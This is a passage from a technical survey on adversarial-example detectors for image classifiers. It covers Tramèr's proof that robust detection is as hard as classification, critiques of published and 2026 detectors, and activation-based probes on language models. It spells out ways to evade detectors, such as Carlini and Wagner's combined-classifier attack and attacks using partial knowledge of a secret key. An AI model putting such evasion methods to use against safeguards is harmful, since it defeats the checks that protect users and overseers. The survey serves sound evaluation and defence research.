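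4. Save both sets through one pipeline. Use the same program, file type and whole-number pixel values for every image. Photographs also need the same dimensions, the same JPEG settings and the same number of compressions, because a second compression changes a picture again. Reload the files and discard any adversarial image that no longer fools the classifier. This removes number format and compression history as explanations.

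## What a detector can claim: a hardness proof and current practice

Controls can show where a gap comes from, but not whether a detector built on it is secure, because an attacker may be able to avoid leaving a trace even if the trace is real. For example, the trace that SRNet found in image files mostly disappeared when the attacker rounded pixel values more carefully.

Experiments can only test the attacks that somebody runs, but Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a result that covers every attack up to a given size. Anyone with a robust detector can build a robust classifier from it, although the classifier may be far too slow to use. Robust classifiers have been very hard to build, so the theorem is a reason to doubt claims of robust detection.

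### From detector to classifier

A classifier is robust on an image at distance ε if it gives the correct label to every image within ε of it, including the image itself. Tramèr treats a detector as a classifier with one extra output, "reject". If x is a clean image with correct label y, the detector f is robust on x at distance ε when

f(x) = y, and f(x′) is either y or "reject" for every x′ within ε of x

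The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. Robust accuracy is the share of images on which the classifier or detector is robust. The theorem states that a detector with a certain robust accuracy at distance ε yields a classifier with at least that robust accuracy at distance ε/2.

The classifier runs the detector on its input image x′. If the detector accepts x′, the classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects x′, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that image.

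To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x′. The search always finds an image that the detector accepts, because x is one and lies within ε/2 of x′. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 from x′, and therefore at most ε from x. The detector is robust at that distance, so any image it accepts there has the label y.

For example, put a 3 at position 0 on a line and a 7 at position 10. The detector accepts points within 1 of either digit and rejects the rest, so it is robust at distance 8. If an attacker moves the 3 to position 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8. The points labelled 7 start at 9, so the detector accepts only points between 0 and 1 in that range, and the classifier correctly answers 3.

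Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two wrong digits but can correct only one.

The search makes the classifier slow. Even if each value in a CIFAR-10 image can change by at most one grey level, there are 3³⁰⁷² images to consider, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

A second theorem shows the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if any other image within ε/2 gets a different label. It is also slow, and it may reject clean images on which the classifier is not robust.

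Detection and classification are therefore equally hard, apart from the factor of 2 and the computing time. The result should worry designers of detectors less if slow classifiers could easily be very robust, because a robust detector would then imply nothing surprising. Tramèr thinks such classifiers are unlikely to be easy to build, because the new classifier needs no training images beyond those used for the detector, and a shortage of data seems to limit robustness more than a shortage of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, training on adversarial images already gives 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but much less on new images. This is a judgement, and Tramèr accepts that nobody knows whether unlimited computing at test time would help.

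Certified defences, which come with a proof that no perturbation up to a given size succeeds, fit the factor of 2 closely. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr cites a certified classifier with a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and a certified detector with 37% at 8/255. At double those distances, the figures are 33% for classification at 8/255 and 32% for detection at 16/255.

### A check of 14 published detectors

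Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. When a paper gave only error rates, he estimated that the detector's robust accuracy was at least

1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate + error rate on clean images)

The false negative rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector misses. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published figures implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known at half the perturbation distance used to test the detector.

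The table gives five of his comparisons, including those for detectors by Miller and colleagues and by Roth and colleagues. The Roth detector is one of the two exceptions.

| Detector | Dataset | Limit on the attack | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | L2 size of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 size of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
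| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 size of 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | at least 66% | 79% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 per value | at least 76% | 30% |

The last comparison is approximate because Hendrycks and Gimpel used Tiny-ImageNet, which has fewer classes than ImageNet. The warning is consistent with the low detection rates that Lu and colleagues had measured for local intrinsic dimensionality.

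Another of the 14 papers shows that an evaluation can go badly wrong even when its attack takes the detector into account. It reports that a detector on MNIST missed at most 5% of attacks with an L2 size of up to 8.9, while flagging up to 20% of clean digits. But 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget could replace a 3 with a real 7, which no detector should flag. The paper's attack must have failed to find such replacements.

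A fair objection is that many of these papers never claimed so much. Most tested a few fixed attacks, and a detector can catch those and still miss others. Tramèr treats the results as estimates of the worst case. His comparison gives good reason to think they are poor estimates, but it doesn't cast doubt on the measurements themselves.

### Why the border rule is no counterexample

On MNIST, a rule that flags ink in constant pixels should catch nearly every ordinary attack, and it needs almost no computation. Nobody has turned this rule into a robust classifier, but that doesn't conflict with the theorem, because the rule is not robust in Tramèr's sense. His definition covers every image within ε, and some of these images, including those from attacks confined to the early components, fool the classifier while leaving those pixels blank.

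Suppose an attack alters the strokes of a 3 so that a classifier labels it a 7, and also brightens a few corner pixels. The border rule rejects the image, so Tramèr's construction searches for a nearby image that the rule accepts. Setting the corner pixels back to zero produces one. By the rough estimate in the section on training, the border accounts for only about 6% of the change in the classifier's output, so the classifier will usually still label this image a 7, and the construction will return the wrong answer.

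### What to ask of a new detector

Carlini and Wagner end their 2017 paper with five recommendations, and remark that most of the papers they examined follow none of them.

They ask researchers to test against the strongest known attacks. The fast gradient sign method is a reasonable first test, but its inventors designed it to show that neural networks behave almost linearly, not to find the best adversarial images.

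They also ask for a detector-aware attack, and explain how to build one. Suppose a classifier has N labels and gives label i the raw score Z(x)ᵢ. A separate detector network has an output D(x), which is positive for images that it flags. The attacker combines the two into a single classifier with N + 1 labels:

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for the original labels

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ for the extra label

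If the highest original score is 10 and D(x) is 0.5, the extra label scores 15, so G chooses it. If D(x) is −0.5, the extra label scores only 5, so G chooses the original label that scored 10. Any image that G gives an original label has therefore passed the detector, and if that label is wrong, the image has also fooled the classifier. The attacker can search for such an image by running the usual Carlini-Wagner attack on G.

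The attack succeeded every time against a detector of this kind on MNIST. A detector's benefit is therefore how much larger it forces the perturbation to be. The table gives the mean L2 size of perturbations that fooled the classifier and evaded the detector.

| Detector to evade | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 0.169 |
| Extra "adversarial" label in the classifier | 2.26 | less than 5% larger |
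| Separate network that reads the image | 2.31 | less than 5% larger |
| Separate network that reads inner layers | – | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | 3.81 | fails even without evasion |
| Random switching-off | 3.68 | 1.1 |

The last two detectors have a real effect on MNIST, where people begin to notice perturbations of that size. On CIFAR-10, even a perturbation of 1.1 is invisible. These results depend on Carlini and Wagner's attacks, so a better attack might need smaller perturbations.

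Their third recommendation is to report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, because a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if all its errors are missed attacks, but useless if it flags many clean images. The fourth is to use datasets besides MNIST.

The fifth is to release the code. They had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors in their study because the code was not public, even after they contacted the researchers. This weakens some of their results, since a rebuilt detector may fail because it differs from the original, as with the changed rule in Li and Li's cascade.

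### The case for a narrower claim

A detector that fails against informed attackers may still catch uninformed ones, as the 2016 detector does on MNIST. Many attackers may run a published program, and a filter that stops them is worth having if it takes little compute and raises few false alarms.

This defence relies on secrecy, but an attacker who knows only the type of detector can evade it nearly as well as one who has the detector itself. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the classifier with the extra "adversarial" label, each on a different half of the MNIST training set. Images designed to evade one copy evaded the other 98% of the time. The changes to these images had a mean L2 size of 5.3, compared with 5.1 in the same test without a detector.

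A claim about a detector can still be true and useful if it is explicitly limited to particular attacks, a particular dataset, a given false positive rate and attackers who don't know about the detector. A claim based on the border trace also requires new digits to have borders as blank as those in MNIST.

### Two detectors from 2026

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that doesn't need access to the classifier. It uses CLIP, a model that converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a suitable caption get similar lists. The detector measures how similar a picture is to ten captions, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", and standardises the ten similarities using 200 clean pictures. The score is the projection of these standardised similarities onto the first principal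 component of the clean pictures' similarities. Hendrycks and Gimpel instead used the lowest-ranked components.

In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) compare a picture's neighbours in a neural network's feature space with its neighbours among the pictures themselves after a form of rounding to prime numbers. The rounding multiplies each pixel value by 10ᵏ, drops the fraction, moves to the next prime below or above, and divides by 10ᵏ. A secret key, which is a list of bits, sets the direction for each pixel. With k = 2, for example, a value of 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41. An SVM then classifies the picture using six measures of how much the two neighbourhoods differ.

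| | Krakover and colleagues | Kaul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Tiny-ImageNet and StreetSurfaceVis (photographs of road surfaces) | CIFAR-10, ImageNet, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST (Japanese characters), plus three photograph collections for vision-language models |
| Attacks | Seven, including the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool | Sixteen, including most of the same ones, patches, rotation and blur |
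| Noise control | None in the main paper | Gaussian noise |
| Format control | None in the main paper | None described with the attack settings |
| Detector-aware attack | None in the main paper | Yes, with and without the secret key |

#### The CLIP detector

With the Wide-ResNet classifier, the CLIP detector's AUROC was at least 99.4% against the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and two similar attacks, but only about 78% against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. With the ConvNeXt-Tiny classifier, it was about 63% against the last two attacks.

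A simple comparison in the same paper suggests why. Krakover and colleagues also tested a standard wavelet method that estimates how much noise a picture contains. With Wide-ResNet, it had an AUROC of 99.64% against the fast gradient sign method, the same as the CLIP detector, and 97.68% against AutoAttack. Against Carlini-Wagner it was at chance. So a noise estimate alone can achieve most of the CLIP detector's performance on the noisier attacks. Krakover and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool mostly change pixels along the edges of objects, while the other perturbations look more like random noise. Testing the CLIP detector on clean pictures with added noise as large as the attacks' perturbations would show how much of its signal is specific to attacks. Its AUROC of 78% against Carlini-Wagner is more interesting, because the noise estimate can't explain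 it.

The method also depends more on known attacks than the term "zero-shot" suggests. The researchers chose the captions by how well they worked on a validation set, and this choice matters a lot, since the caption "A noisy image" was useless. They also used clean and adversarial pictures to choose PCA over other ways of combining the similarities. The validation results for PCA match the main results for the same classifier to the last digit on all seven attacks, so the two sets of pictures may have been the same. Choosing PCA made little difference, since it averaged 92.5% and the next best method averaged 91.5%.

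The paper reports only AUROCs, but a very high AUROC limits the error rates. At any threshold, the false positive rate times the false negative rate can't exceed 1 minus the AUROC. So with an AUROC of 99.75%, the figure for AutoAttack on Wide-ResNet, a detector that flags 1% of clean pictures misses at most 25% of attacks. For an AUROC of 78%, the same calculation gives no limit.

A detector-aware attack looks straightforward. CLIP is public and the captions are in the paper, so an attacker could estimate the score with 200 clean pictures of their own and add it to the attack's loss. Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran attacks of this kind on a similar detector, and its AUROC fell to about 80%.

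#### The detector with a proof

Kaul and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions and with high probability, the two neighbourhoods differ by at most U for a clean picture and by at least L for an adversarial one. If L is larger than U, a threshold between them separates the two kinds of picture. But the theorem only guarantees a gap of "at least L − U or zero, whichever is larger" (or the same with clean and adversarial exchanged). When the two ranges overlap, that minimum is zero, so the theorem does not establish that there is any gap.

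The condition for a useful guarantee is demanding. The bounds are

L = 2θ(1 − θ) · (γ − D)² and U = 4(1 − 1/K) · (R₁ + R₂)²

where L is zero if D exceeds γ. K is the number of neighbours, and R₁ and R₂ limit how far a clean picture's neighbours lie from it in the two spaces. For an adversarial picture, θ is the share of its neighbours that lie in a distant group in the network's space, γ is the gap between that group and the nearer one, and D is the largest distance between its neighbours in the prime-rounded space. The factor 2θ(1 − θ) is at most ½. With K = 8, the value in the experiments, L exceeds U only if γ is larger than D plus about 2.6 times R₁ + R₂. The theorem does not show that real attacks create such a large gap, so the case for the detector rests mainly on the experiments.

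The primes' contribution is also unclear. The widest gap between primes below 10,000 is 36, so with k = 4 the rounding moves each pixel by less than one grey level. With k = 8 it moves a pixel by less than a thousandth of a grey level, which leaves the picture practically unchanged. Accuracy was nearly the same for every k from 3 to 8, but Kaul and colleagues report that evenly spaced rounding cuts it from 94% to 62%. Evenly spaced rounding that fine would also leave the picture practically unchanged, so the drop probably comes from a coarser grid or some other difference in the set-up.

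The experimental results look strong at first. On CIFAR-10, the detector's accuracy was above 95% for 12 of the first 13 attacks. When trained only on the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, it was at least 93.5% accurate on four other attacks.

The noise control is harder to interpret because Kaul and colleagues don't say which two sets of pictures the detector was separating. They report an accuracy of 96.43% and an AUROC of 0.99 under Gaussian noise, and conclude that ordinary noise doesn't set off the detector. That follows if it was separating adversarial pictures from noisy ones, but if it was separating noisy pictures from clean ones, the result shows that noise does set it off.

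Their list of attacks suggests the second reading is right. It includes a blur of fixed strength, a rotation by 8 degrees and changes to five random pixels, none of which involves searching for a wrong label. The same paper also counts blur among the natural corruptions. The detector was right 85.7%, 95.9% and 97.0% of the time on these three attacks, respectively. Unless the researchers kept only the pictures that the classifier got wrong, the detector was flagging ordinary image damage.

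The detector-aware tests are a real strength. The attacker knows the design but not the key, and tries to keep the picture's features close to those of the clean original, averaged over many possible keys. Accuracy fell to between 84% and 90%. Kaul and colleagues then revealed part of the key:

| Share of the key known | Detection rate on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.7% |
| 25% | 81.2% |
| 50% | 76.2% |
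| 75% | 65.3% |
| 100% | 55.2% |

When the attacker has the whole key, the detector does little better than guessing. The result is still respectable for a narrow claim, since systems often keep a key secret. But the attacker's penalty measures feature similarity, and a search that directly targets the SVM's score might work better when the attacker lacks the key.

Against AutoAttack at 8/255, the detector caught 96.6% of adversarial images. Its combined accuracy of 94.1% implies that 91.6% of clean images passed the detector and were classified correctly. By Tramèr's check, these figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 100 − 3.4 − 8.4 = 88%, compared with 79% for the best classifier at 4/255 in his survey. A secret key does not remove the conflict, because his definition includes every adversarial image that exists, whether or not an attacker can find it. Most likely, many undetected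 adversarial images exist, and AutoAttack did not search for them because it does not take the detector into account.

### Detectors that read a language model's activations

Similar methods are now in use on text. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, propose a single method for adversarial images, machine-written text, watermarks and false statements by language models. It passes each input through a trained network and records the activations, the numbers that one of the network's layers produces. If z is the list of activations, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix for normal inputs, the score is the Mahalanobis distance

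(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) = Σⱼ (uⱼᵀ(z − μ))² / λⱼ

Σⱼ means a sum over the principal components of the activations, so the right-hand side is the sum of the squared whitened coefficients. The score is therefore very sensitive to directions in which normal inputs hardly vary, as is the 2016 detector. Zhang and colleagues require every variance to stay above a small positive limit, which serves the same purpose as Hendrycks and Gimpel's 10⁻¹¹.

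They also ignore unusual inputs when estimating the covariance, so that a few corrupted examples can't distort it. This could make an artefact worse on data like MNIST. If only a few digits have ink in a corner, the method may discard them as outliers and treat the corner as constant.

For machine-written text, the network is RoBERTa, a language model, and the normal inputs are answers written by people. One version of the detector had an AUROC of 0.969 on answers from GPT-5.4, but 0.80 and 0.82 on answers from two Gemini models. In the test with an AUROC of 0.80, it caught 83% of machine-written answers and wrongly flagged 43% of human ones. The models answered the same questions as the people, which controls for subject matter, but differences in length or layout could still explain part of the gap.

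The watermark test has a better control. Zhang and colleagues compare watermarked text with human writing and also with unwatermarked text from the same language model. A detector that only recognises machine writing would fail the second comparison.

Researchers often support such detectors with a plot of the activations along their first two principal components, in which the two kinds of input form separate clouds. Suppose the plot shows harmful and harmless requests to a language model, in equal numbers. If the two means differ by Δ and both clouds have covariance W, the covariance of all the points together is

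C = W + ¼ΔΔᵀ

If every direction has variance 1 within each cloud and Δ has length 6, the variance along Δ is 1 + 36/4 = 10. The first component then points along Δ, and the clouds separate cleanly. The plot shows that the averages of the two sets differ by much more than the points within each set vary. But any consistent difference between the sets will produce the same separation. If all the harmful requests are questions and all the harmless ones are commands, the plot may show only that grammatical difference.

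A researcher can control for format by putting both kinds of request in the same templates, and for wording by writing harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" Word counts are a useful baseline. If they separate the original sets as well as the activations do, the separation in the activations is no evidence that the model recognises harm. Testing on requests from a different source shows whether the detector has learned features specific to one collection.

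Even after these controls, the plot doesn't show that the language model uses the direction Δ. To test that, a researcher would have to change the activations along Δ and see whether the model's answers change.

A plot without separate clouds is equally weak evidence that the activations contain no signal. Suppose the means differ by 2 along a direction in which each cloud has a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold halfway between the means would separate the two sets almost perfectly. But the total variance along that direction is 0.01 + 1 = 1.01, so if two other directions each have a variance of 100, the plot won't show the separation. Li and Li's hidden-layer results on ImageNet had this pattern.
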